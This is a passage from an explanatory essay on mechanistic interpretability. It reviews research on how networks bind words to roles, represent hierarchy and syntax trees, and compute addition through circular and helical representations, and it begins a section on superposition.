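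*Opening the AI black box* (2024) started with networks that had no such restriction. Its method, MIPS, tries to reduce a small network's activity to a limited set of states, then searches for a formula that computes each state from the previous one. MIPS produced working Python code for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. All 62 were tasks that a small network could learn, and such tasks are also the most likely to have a short program.

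*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates transformers into RASP, a programming language whose commands correspond to operations a transformer can perform. Each network in the study learned a single artificial task. Those that still worked on inputs longer than any in their training often contained a simple program. Simple programs are more likely in this group, since a network that had memorised special cases would probably fail on longer inputs. The paper leaves open whether language models, which learn a huge number of tasks at once, contain a separate small program for each.

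*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) translates language models into programs one attention head at a time. Another language model helps write candidate programs, and the program that best matches each head replaces it. The paper reports that programs can describe "a substantial fraction" of attention patterns, and that replacing heads with these programs hardly changes the model's behaviour.

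This is the closest anyone has come to rewriting part of a working language model as code, but it covers the easier part. A head that always attends to the previous word can be written as a one-line program, whatever the rest of the model is like. Other heads may also compensate for a poor replacement, as with ablation. And a program for attention describes where the model gets information from, not what the blocks of ordinary neurons then do with it.

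### Symbols at work, or a description from outside?

A formula can fit a network perfectly and still describe things that the network doesn't contain. McCoy and colleagues give the example of a network that records only each letter's position from the left. A formula with positions from both ends would fit it just as well, because it can ignore the positions from the right. So the researchers claim only that networks use some tensor product, not that their analysis has found the right one. They also don't claim that networks actually multiply fillers by roles. They compare their work to describing a finished feather rather than finding out how feathers grow.

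Editing a model's activity with a formula gives better evidence than showing that the formula fits the activity. McCoy and colleagues gave a language model the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", then used their formula to edit the model's activity, moving "clever" from the role of the subject's adjective to that of the object's. The model then behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Later layers must therefore use the activity that the formula describes, in roughly the way it describes. This result and the tests with unfamiliar pairs make it likely that language models bind words to roles, at least in short sentences with a simple structure.

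The evidence for rules is weaker. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for both structured representations and processes that respond to that structure. The best example of such a process in a large model is a set of attention heads that complete three-word patterns, but even there the symbols keep traces of the words they stand for. Smolensky expected something like this in 1990, when he wrote that discrete symbol manipulation could only approximate the processes that handle language.

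## Is the internal structure of networks hierarchical?

Most of the evidence that language models bind words to roles comes from short sentences with a flat list of roles, but real sentences have nested structure. In "the doctor who helped the lawyer left", the subject of "left" is a phrase with its own verb and object. Many researchers therefore expect a capable network to be hierarchical inside, but they use the word in three senses. It can mean that later layers represent more abstract properties than earlier ones. It can mean that representations encode trees, such as the grammatical tree of a sentence or the family tree that puts dogs under mammals. It can also mean that some processes direct others. Simon's definition of hierarchy did not require this third property.

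### Small functions inside large ones

Tomaso Poggio, a computational neuroscientist at MIT, has a very general argument for expecting hierarchy, based on a property called compositional sparsity. A function of d inputs has this property if you can build it by feeding small functions into one another, where each depends on only a few variables and the number of these functions grows no faster than a fixed power of d.

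For example, parity over 7 inputs would take 64 combinations in Mingard's networks, but six steps are enough if later steps can use the results of earlier ones. Each step checks whether two values differ, starting with pairs of inputs and continuing with the results until one value is left.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, proves that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if the number of steps needed to compute it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The proof translates the computation into a circuit of logic gates, which are the small functions that make up the original function. Each gate has a bounded number of inputs, and the number of gates also grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

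Earlier work by Poggio and colleagues showed why depth helps with such functions. Suppose a network has to approximate a function of 8 variables, with a bounded slope, to within 0.1. Ignoring constants, a network with a single layer may need about 10⁸ neurons. If the function is a tree of seven two-variable functions and the network has the same shape, it needs only about 7 × 10² = 700.

*The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (Poggio and Gabrieli, 2026) concludes that deep networks are the right kind of model for learning, and that compositional sparsity explains how interpretability can arise. The compositional sparsity theorem doesn't fully support these conclusions, because it concerns the function to be learned, and many different circuits can compute the same function, including tangles of a million gates that nobody could read. Running a trained network is also an efficient computation,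 so the theorem applies to both orderly and messy networks and can't be used to distinguish them.

The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent will find a suitable circuit. To argue that it will, Poggio and Gabrieli add a second principle, genericity, which they call more conjectural. Under this principle, the functions we care about have strong simple components, such as a linear trend, that training can follow. Parity has none, since knowing even six of the seven inputs doesn't help you predict the answer.

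### From edges to objects

The best evidence that later layers are more abstract comes from vision. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus collected the image patches that most strongly activated features in each layer of a photograph classifier. Features in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures, those in the fourth to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. Olah and colleagues also traced some of the connections in InceptionV1, where line detectors feed curve detectors, which feed detectors for more complex shapes.

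This order comes partly from the design of these networks. A neuron in the first layer receives input from a patch only a few pixels wide, so it could not detect a whole dog no matter how long the network was trained. Transformers don't have this restriction because they use attention.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) examines the layers of Claude models. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in each layer for every token in the vocabulary. On average over a thousand texts, a small push in that direction makes the model more likely to output the token, either immediately or later in the text. Comparing a layer's activity with all these directions gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output.

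In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. In the middle of "crookedly", the top words changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" over successive layers, then switched to the rest of "crookedly" in the last few. Abstraction therefore rises and then falls, which makes sense for a model that has to end each step with a particular token. The vision sequence ends with objects because the classifier only has to name them.

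The steps of a calculation also appear in order through the layers. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 had 21 at the top of the list about 71 per cent of the way through its layers. 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only near the end. Copying activity between runs confirmed that the model used these values at those depths.

The lens produces noise in roughly the first third of the layers. These layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to read them. A test that doesn't use the lens suggests that the model's activity does change around the depth where the noise ends. When the team blended the input vectors for two countries, activity in the early layers varied smoothly with the blend, but from about 38 per cent depth it settled close to the activity for one country or the other.

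### Measuring a parse tree

A layer can represent abstract properties without representing how the parts of a sentence fit together. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning proposed the structural probe, a way to look for grammatical trees. In the tree for "dogs near cats bark", the verb "bark" links to its subject "dogs", "dogs" links to "near", and "near" links to "cats". "Bark" is therefore one link from "dogs" but three from "cats", even though "cats" is the word next to it in the sentence.

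The probe looks for the same distances in a network's activity. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the representations of two words, a training program searches for a matrix B that makes

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

as close as possible to the number of links between them. The square allows a tree to fit in ordinary space. Put "bark" at (0, 0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0, 0), "near" at (1, 1, 0) and "cats" at (1, 1, 1). Each link is then a step at right angles to the others, and the squared distance from "bark" to "cats" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. To recover a tree for a new sentence, the probe joins its words with the minimum spanning tree.

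In the best layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, the probe recovered about 82 per cent of the links. Joining each word to its neighbour recovered about 49 per cent, and a probe on a network with random weights recovered about 60 per cent. So training adds a good deal of information about grammar that can be recovered with a linear map.

The probe's distances are the same in both directions, so they can't show which of two linked words depends on the other, or whether a noun is a subject or an object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) adds this information by also reading the angle between words. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested probes on grammatical nonsense in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The probes mostly still beat simple baselines but did worse than on ordinary sentences, so part of their success came from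 meaning. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes tend to link words that are close together and do poorly on deeply nested structures, where a tree matters most.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) applied the probe layer by layer to see where each part of the tree appears. In BERT, small phrases emerged in lower layers and links between the main verb and the phrases around it emerged in higher ones, so the order of the layers matches the nesting of the sentence. But a probe only shows that the information is present, and later layers may not use it.

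### Animal, mammal, dog

Concepts can also form a tree. In 2024, Kiho Park and colleagues proposed that each step down the tree adds a vector at right angles to the ones above it. In three dimensions, animal could be (1, 0, 0), mammal (1, 1, 0), bird (1, −1, 0) and dog (1, 1, 1). Moving from mammal to bird changes the second number but not the first, which represents being an animal. They reported this pattern in the vectors that language models use to score possible next tokens.

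Right angles alone are weak evidence, since random vectors in a wide network are also nearly at right angles. The method also works only for single-token concepts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) covers multi-token names such as Babe Ruth, using a linear map from a concept's representation in an earlier layer to its category's representation in a later one. The paper also distinguishes between changing a concept's category and showing that the change fits the wider hierarchy. For example, an edit that turns a dog into a bird should also make the model more likely to predict feathers.

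*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the pattern to which words appear together. "Dog" and "cat" share many neighbouring words, and share fewer with "eagle". Models trained on similar text should then acquire similar trees of concepts, whether or not they use them to reason. (Sparse autoencoders also split broad features into narrower ones as their dictionaries grow, but this may come from the dictionary and not the model.)

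### Tree or word order?

Researchers test whether a network uses grammatical trees by training it on data that fit two rules and seeing which one it applies to new cases. The standard task is turning statements into questions. English speakers follow the rule of moving the auxiliary (a verb such as "does") that belongs to the main verb, which requires knowing the sentence's structure. The other, simpler rule is to move whichever auxiliary comes first.

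| Statement | Tree rule | Word-order rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |

In training, the experimenters give the network questions only for statements like the one in the first row. They then test it on statements like the one in the second row, where a network that follows the tree rule scores 100 per cent and one that follows word order scores 0. Chomsky argued that children reliably choose the tree rule although they rarely hear a sentence that distinguishes the two rules.

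Early results suggested that networks generalise by word order. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, found that only networks with a built-in tree structure consistently followed the tree rule. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) reported that transformers also generalise by word order.

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that such experiments had stopped too soon. Researchers usually end training when performance on familiar kinds of sentence stops improving. At that point, average accuracy on the new kind was below 40 per cent. With much longer training, it rose to between 80 and 90 per cent for networks of the best depth. Very shallow and very deep networks rarely succeeded.

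The training objective also affects whether transformers learn the tree rule. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five objectives and found that only predicting every token, including those in the statement, consistently led to the tree rule. They suggest that a tree-based grammar is often the simplest explanation of the whole text, which fits the proposed bias towards simple functions. In a case where a word-order grammar was the better explanation, the transformers did not learn the tree rule.

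Ahuja and colleagues also extracted two smaller networks from one trained model by removing attention heads, one that followed the tree rule and one that followed word order. Both remained throughout training, even when the whole model followed only one rule. A network may therefore have learned both rules rather than just one.

In the standard task, the network turns some statements into questions and copies others unchanged. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, varied the copied statements. When all of them had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", most training runs learned the tree rule. When none did, all 50 runs failed to learn it. With such a clause in the way, nearby words are not enough to predict the verb.

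The variety of sentence structures among the copied statements also affected what networks learned. With fewer than 5 structures, networks memorised the ones they had seen. With 5 to 20, their accuracy on new questions swung up and down during training, and with 50 or more they settled on a rule.

Identical data and settings can still produce different results. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 six-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Nine-tenths of the copied statements favoured the tree rule. Most of the transformers scored 100 per cent on the new questions, but some scored 0. Three-layer networks clustered around 70 per cent and applied neither rule consistently.

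Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a transformer's internal computation resembles one that combines words along a tree. Networks of the depth that did best on the test were the most tree-like. But in every network, even those that failed the test, the best-matching trees came to resemble the correct grammatical ones. Because a network can organise words in roughly the right tree and still apply the wrong rule, a successful probe should be interpreted cautiously.

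These experiments mostly use artificial sentences with tiny vocabularies. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained networks on speech addressed to children and found that the networks' choice depended on which two auxiliaries the sentence contained, so neither general rule describes them well.

If networks learned an abstract preference for trees, it should carry over to a new language. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* using subject-verb agreement, as in "dogs on the donkey play", where the verb agrees with "dogs" rather than the nearer "donkey". They trained models first on one language, with or without sentences that favour the tree rule, and then on English without such sentences. On the main English test, where guessing scores 50 per cent, including these sentences in the German training raised accuracy from 52.8 to 54.5 per cent.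 Including them in the Japanese training raised it by only half a percentage point.

When the first language was also English, the gain was 5.5 points, but it disappeared when the experimenters gave the same words different token numbers in the two stages. Most of the transfer seems to have depended on shared vocabulary, at least in models of this size.

Changing a network's design can strengthen its preference for trees. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) gave transformers a memory that retrieves the most recent item first, which suits nested clauses. These transformers favoured the tree rule much more strongly than standard ones, especially in question formation, though results varied between tasks. Design, data, training and luck can therefore combine to produce this preference, and capable learners need not all share it.

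### A shared workspace

Global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain, is the closest counterpart to the idea that some processes direct others. In this theory, many specialised processes run automatically, while a small shared store makes selected information available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a store in Claude and called their candidate the J-space. It consists of combinations of the directions that the Jacobian lens finds. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity.

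To see what the J-space does, researchers swapped concepts within it. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6, although the prompt contains neither animal's name. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

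Activity outside the J-space could also represent the concept, so they split the representation of each unspoken concept into a part inside the J-space and a larger remainder. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and the figure fell to 6 per cent when they stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space.

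Other tasks do not depend on the J-space. After a Spanish passage, the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the same language, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice tests or on judging whether a text was positive or negative.

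This is good evidence for two levels of processing, but weaker evidence that one level commands the other. Information in the J-space can influence the processes that read it without commanding them. The result closest to a command came from a test where Claude had to repeat or switch its last choice. The J-space contained words such as "repeat" or "switch", and exchanging them reversed the choice. However, Gurnee and colleagues do not show that the remaining processing consists of separate modules, and they don't know what puts a concept into the J-space. Their method also treats the J-space's contents as a flat collection, so it can't show whether the concepts form a tree or how they bind to roles.

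Anthropic published responses from outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, see many parallels with the brain. They also note that the J-space lacks the dedicated neurons their theory predicts. They think the 25 directions amount to only one or two coherent ideas per layer.

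Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings in an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He thinks any model that reasons in several steps needs somewhere to keep intermediate results, and that it is efficient for the many circuits that produce or use a concept to share one direction for it. If he is right, other capable models should develop a similar store. He was less convinced by the more specific claims about the J-space, and noted that when a concept passes only between two particular circuits, they may not use the shared direction for it.

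## Do networks solve problems with algorithms or with collections of heuristics?

When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 appearing in order, but not how the model added 4 and 17. The model might use an algorithm, one procedure that gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, or it might combine many heuristics, rules of thumb that each cover only some pairs. Researchers have traced arithmetic further than other abilities, and the most complete accounts are of small networks that only do addition.

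### Adding angles on a circle

Addition modulo 12 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 12, as a clock does. A meeting that starts at 8 and lasts 7 hours ends at 3. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer had learned addition modulo 113 by placing the numbers on circles and adding their angles. Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, called this method the Clock.

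On a circle of 12 numbers, the number t sits at an angle of 30t degrees, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. So 8 is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.866), and 7 is at 210°, or (−0.866, −0.5). Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

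The point (0, 1) is at 90°, the position of 3. The network doesn't have to compute 15 and subtract 12, because angles wrap around at 360°. It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With more numbers on the circle, the runner-up scores almost as high as the right answer. On a circle of 59, the modulus in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, it scores 0.994 against the right answer's 1, so a little noise could produce the wrong answer. Networks therefore use several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Suppose consecutive numbers are 3 places apart on one circle, 15 on another and 17 on a third. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on at least one of the others. When the network adds the three scores,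 the right answer gets 3 and the runner-up about 1.9.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the circles appear consistently across studies of modular addition. A circle needs only two dimensions, whereas a general theory of classifiers predicts that 59 possible answers should spread over 58.

### The pizza method

The Clock has to multiply cos a by cos b. Attention can multiply one input by another, but an ordinary neuron cannot. When Zhong and colleagues trained networks whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight, the networks used another method, which the researchers named the Pizza.

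The Pizza averages the two points and uses the direction of the average. The average of 8 and 7 is (−0.683, −0.683), at 225°. This is halfway between the two inputs, so doubling it gives the sum of their angles, 450°, which is the same as 90°, and the answer is again 3. The numbers 1 and 2 average to a point at 45°, on the other side of the centre, and doubling that also gives 90°. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its average on the same line through the centre, so the disc divides into slices like a pizza, with one answer for each pair of opposite slices.

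The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. More generally, the score for the right answer is

|cos((a − b)/2)|,

where a and b are the two angles. It is 0.97 for 8 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 5, which are nearly opposite. In a Clock network, the score should not depend on how far apart the numbers are.

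Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. When they kept only one circle of a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The network added only a third of all pairs correctly with that one circle, but 91 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others.

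Some networks contained both methods, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Small changes in design had produced different circuits from the same data, which looked like a serious problem for universality.

### One method or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these are versions of one method. They compared it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a network, the neurons tuned to one circle narrow the answer down to numbers close together on that circle, and only the right answer fits every circle. The match is only approximate, because a prime number such as 59 has no smaller factors to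 provide exact remainders.

Under this description, McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed to separate right answers clearly from wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention all matched this prediction. The exception was the simplest design, which had one layer and fixed codes for the inputs and used every possible circle (29 for a modulus of 59). Adding a layer or letting the network learn its own input representations cut the number sharply, but the team does not know why.

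In a second study, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the networks had used the Clock at all. They examined all the neurons tuned to a given circle as a group, in hundreds of networks. In the supposed Clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published, the values entering these neurons formed a flat disc, as the Pizza predicts, with two dimensions capturing more than 99 per cent of the variation. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. However, McCracken and colleagues did find waves that depend on a + b, as in the Clock, in the later layers of deeper transformers.

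A different design that receives the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, produced a doughnut-shaped surface. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened version of this doughnut, and suggest that networks may share either one surface or projections of it.

Whether the method is universal depends on how much detail the description includes. In a detailed description, the networks differ, because they use different circles, and some form discs while others form doughnuts. In the least detailed description, they all "add modulo 59", but this doesn't explain how they do it. The comparison with remainders has an intermediate level of detail, and it is useful because it correctly predicted how the number of circles would grow. Both studies cover only modular addition, though, so they do more to reopen the possibility of universality than to establish it.

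### Two accounts of language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, along with everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. Neurons in the second half of the model then produce the answer, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough.

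Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as the first number being even. One becomes active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to output a number in that range. For 226 − 68, that neuron leaves 31 candidates, and one for results ending in 8 would reduce them to 158, 168 and 178. A few more such patterns could single out 158.

Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". Their program matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one pattern from a list, though an overlap of about 60 per cent counted as a match. They got better evidence by switching off all the neurons for one pattern. This lowered accuracy on the problems the pattern covers from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 points, and usually had less effect on other problems. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because other patterns still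 supported the right answer.

Surprisingly, problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but these neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. The team also examined Pythia at different stages of training, starting from the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic. The patterns were already the main mechanism in that version, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier one.

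Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100, and proposed that each model represents a number a by nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first value grows steadily with the number, while the other eight place it on four circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. On the circle with T = 10, 47 is in the same place as 7, 17 and 27, so this circle gives the last digit. On the circle with T = 100, 47 is nearly halfway round.

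To test whether GPT-J uses the helix for addition, they gave it one sum, such as 12 + 30, and replaced its activity for the first number with values computed from the helix for another number, such as 47. They then measured how much the score of the new answer, 77, increased. The helix values raised it by 7.21, while the model's real activity for the other number raised it by 8.34. The nine directions that captured most of the variation in the activity, chosen without reference to circles, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. So the model uses the helix for addition, but the nine general-purpose directions did better than the helix on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

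In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the final position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. Their evidence shows its inputs and outputs, but they could not find the central step, where the model combines the cosines and sines. The later discovery that even small "Clock" networks have Pizza-like discs is another reason to doubt the name. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest models may use several methods at once.

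### Tracing one answer at a time

Instead of describing addition in general, a researcher can trace how a model reaches one particular answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a tool for this, the attribution graph. It takes several steps to build one:

1. Researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's blocks of ordinary neurons with features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's block and all later blocks.
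2. For a single prompt, they replace the neurons with these features. They add a correction wherever the imitation differs from the real activity, and keep the attention patterns from the original run. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt.
3. They draw arrows between features. The size of an arrow is the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight that connects it to the later one. If the activity is 3 and the weight is 0.5, the arrow contributes 1.5. Adding up all the arrows into a feature gives its total input.
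4. They remove the parts that hardly affect the output. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth, at the cost of about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
5. They label each remaining feature by looking at texts that activate it, and group features with related meanings.
6. They suppress or replace some of these groups in the original model and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

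The last step is essential because two systems can give the same output on one prompt for different reasons. The corrections also hide a good deal of error. Without them, the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model in only half of a set of test cases.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph showed two paths to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. The other was a memorised link directly from Dallas to Austin.

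When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not explain that answer, so the model does use the intermediate step, though it is not the only route to the answer.

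Anthropic's researchers also traced how the same model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer at around 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate were 89, the nearest candidate would be 85, so this method should sometimes produce answers wrong by exactly 10. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which does not match the paths in the graph.

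Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method keeps attention patterns fixed, so it can show what information moved between words but not why it moved.

Cross-layer transcoders may also be biased towards shallow explanations. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows in a toy model that they can turn a circuit with several steps into a sum of single-step circuits, and attributes this to the penalty that keeps most features inactive. The Dallas result is fairly safe, since this bias would hide an intermediate step rather than add a false one. But a graph with many parallel shortcuts might be weak evidence that the model itself uses heuristics.

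### Rival findings or different levels?

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both language-model studies of arithmetic, so the disagreement can't be explained by differences between models. Much of it comes from looking at different things. Take a neuron whose output for a sum s is

max(0, cos(36° × (s − 8)) − 0.9).

The neuron gives 0.1 when s ends in 8 and zero otherwise, because even the closest other digits only reach cos 36° = 0.81, which is below the cut-off. Its output works as a heuristic that detects answers ending in 8, and its value before the cut-off is a smooth wave that repeats every ten numbers, as the helix predicts, so both descriptions of the neuron are correct.

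Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled important neurons in GPT-J in roughly this way, as combinations of waves and straight lines. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75 per cent of the performance. The trace of 36 + 59 also fits both descriptions. The path for the last digit corresponds to the circle with T = 10, and the path for the size could use the straight part of the helix.

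The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and how its parts carry out that procedure. McCracken and colleagues used these levels to explain earlier disagreements about modular addition. The distinction also helps here, because "heuristics" describes what single neurons do and "helix" describes the values that many neurons read and write. To that extent, the two findings are compatible.

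Researchers still disagree about whether the heuristics are independent. Nikankin and colleagues describe them as memorised rules with no single algorithm behind them. If the heuristics all use the same helix, then moving a number on the T = 10 circle should change every last-digit neuron in a coordinated way, and the neurons should also work for sums that were missing from training, some of which separately memorised rules would get wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence favours a shared representation, at least for addition below 100. But nobody has found the step that combines the two numbers, and that step could itself be a collection of special cases.

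These models are small by 2026 standards. They also treat a number such as 226 as a single token, and both teams warn that models with one token per digit may work differently.

### What number representations have in common

If the helix were a natural way to represent numbers, very different systems should learn it. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by looking for patterns that repeat every T numbers in the vectors that models assign to 0 to 999. Patterns with T = 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system trained on ordinary text, from recent transformers to simple word vectors. They also appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the text, which doesn't represent anything about arithmetic. The count presumably has peaks at regular intervals because people write round numbers more often.

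A repeating pattern may therefore be useless for arithmetic. Suppose a system represents a two-digit number by the sum of its digits. The average value rises by 1 with each increase in the last digit, which produces a strong pattern at T = 10. But 29, 38 and 47 all have the value 11, so the value doesn't determine the last digit. If the system gave the tens digit a hundredth of the weight, the pattern would be equally strong, but these numbers would become 9.02, 8.03 and 7.04, and the last digit would be easy to read.

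Fu and colleagues checked for usable information by training a simple classifier to predict the last digit from the vectors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM trained on the same text scored at chance, although its repeating pattern was stronger. The LSTM succeeded once the team gave it the equivalent of a transformer's residual stream. So similar patterns in two networks do not show that both can use them. This objection does not apply to Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, because they put the helix into the model and tested the effect.

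The training text was just as important. When the team swapped the numbers in each passage with those from another, which broke the link between the numbers and the surrounding words, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is, the score fell to chance. The repeating patterns survived both changes.

Networks trained only on addition learned the same usable patterns under both training methods tested when the task required them to add modulo 1,000 at every token. This was the case for numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. When every number and every sum fitted into one token, the patterns varied with the training method and the random start.

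The periods also depended on how the numbers were written. Networks that learned addition in base 10 could separate numbers by their remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, while those that learned it in base 15 could separate them by their remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, which has no factors that would split the problem into smaller independent ones, the classifiers did no better than chance. The circles with T = 2, 5 and 10 in language models therefore probably come more from people's use of base 10 than from the properties of numbers themselves.

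## Do networks store more concepts than they have neurons?

In the early 2020s, neurons that responded to only one thing, such as sums ending in 8, seemed rare in language models. Most neurons that researchers examined responded to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects a decade of these findings. In 2020, for example, Mor Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. According to the same post, GPT-4 later wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, but these captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or less than 2 per cent. GPT-4's limitations may explain some of the failures, but they are unlikely to explain them all.

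A neuron can be polysemantic for more than one reason. In an earlier example, one neuron output fur plus wheels and another output the difference between them. Both neurons are polysemantic, but two neurons are enough for two features, so the right choice of directions separates them exactly. Superposition is the stronger claim that a layer has more features than neurons. In that case, no choice of directions separates them all exactly, so the features must interfere with one another.

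### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that gradient descent can produce superposition. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into fewer numbers and then recover it:

x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The smallest interesting case has three equally important features and two dimensions. If the features are rare, the best directions are 120 degrees apart and point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866).

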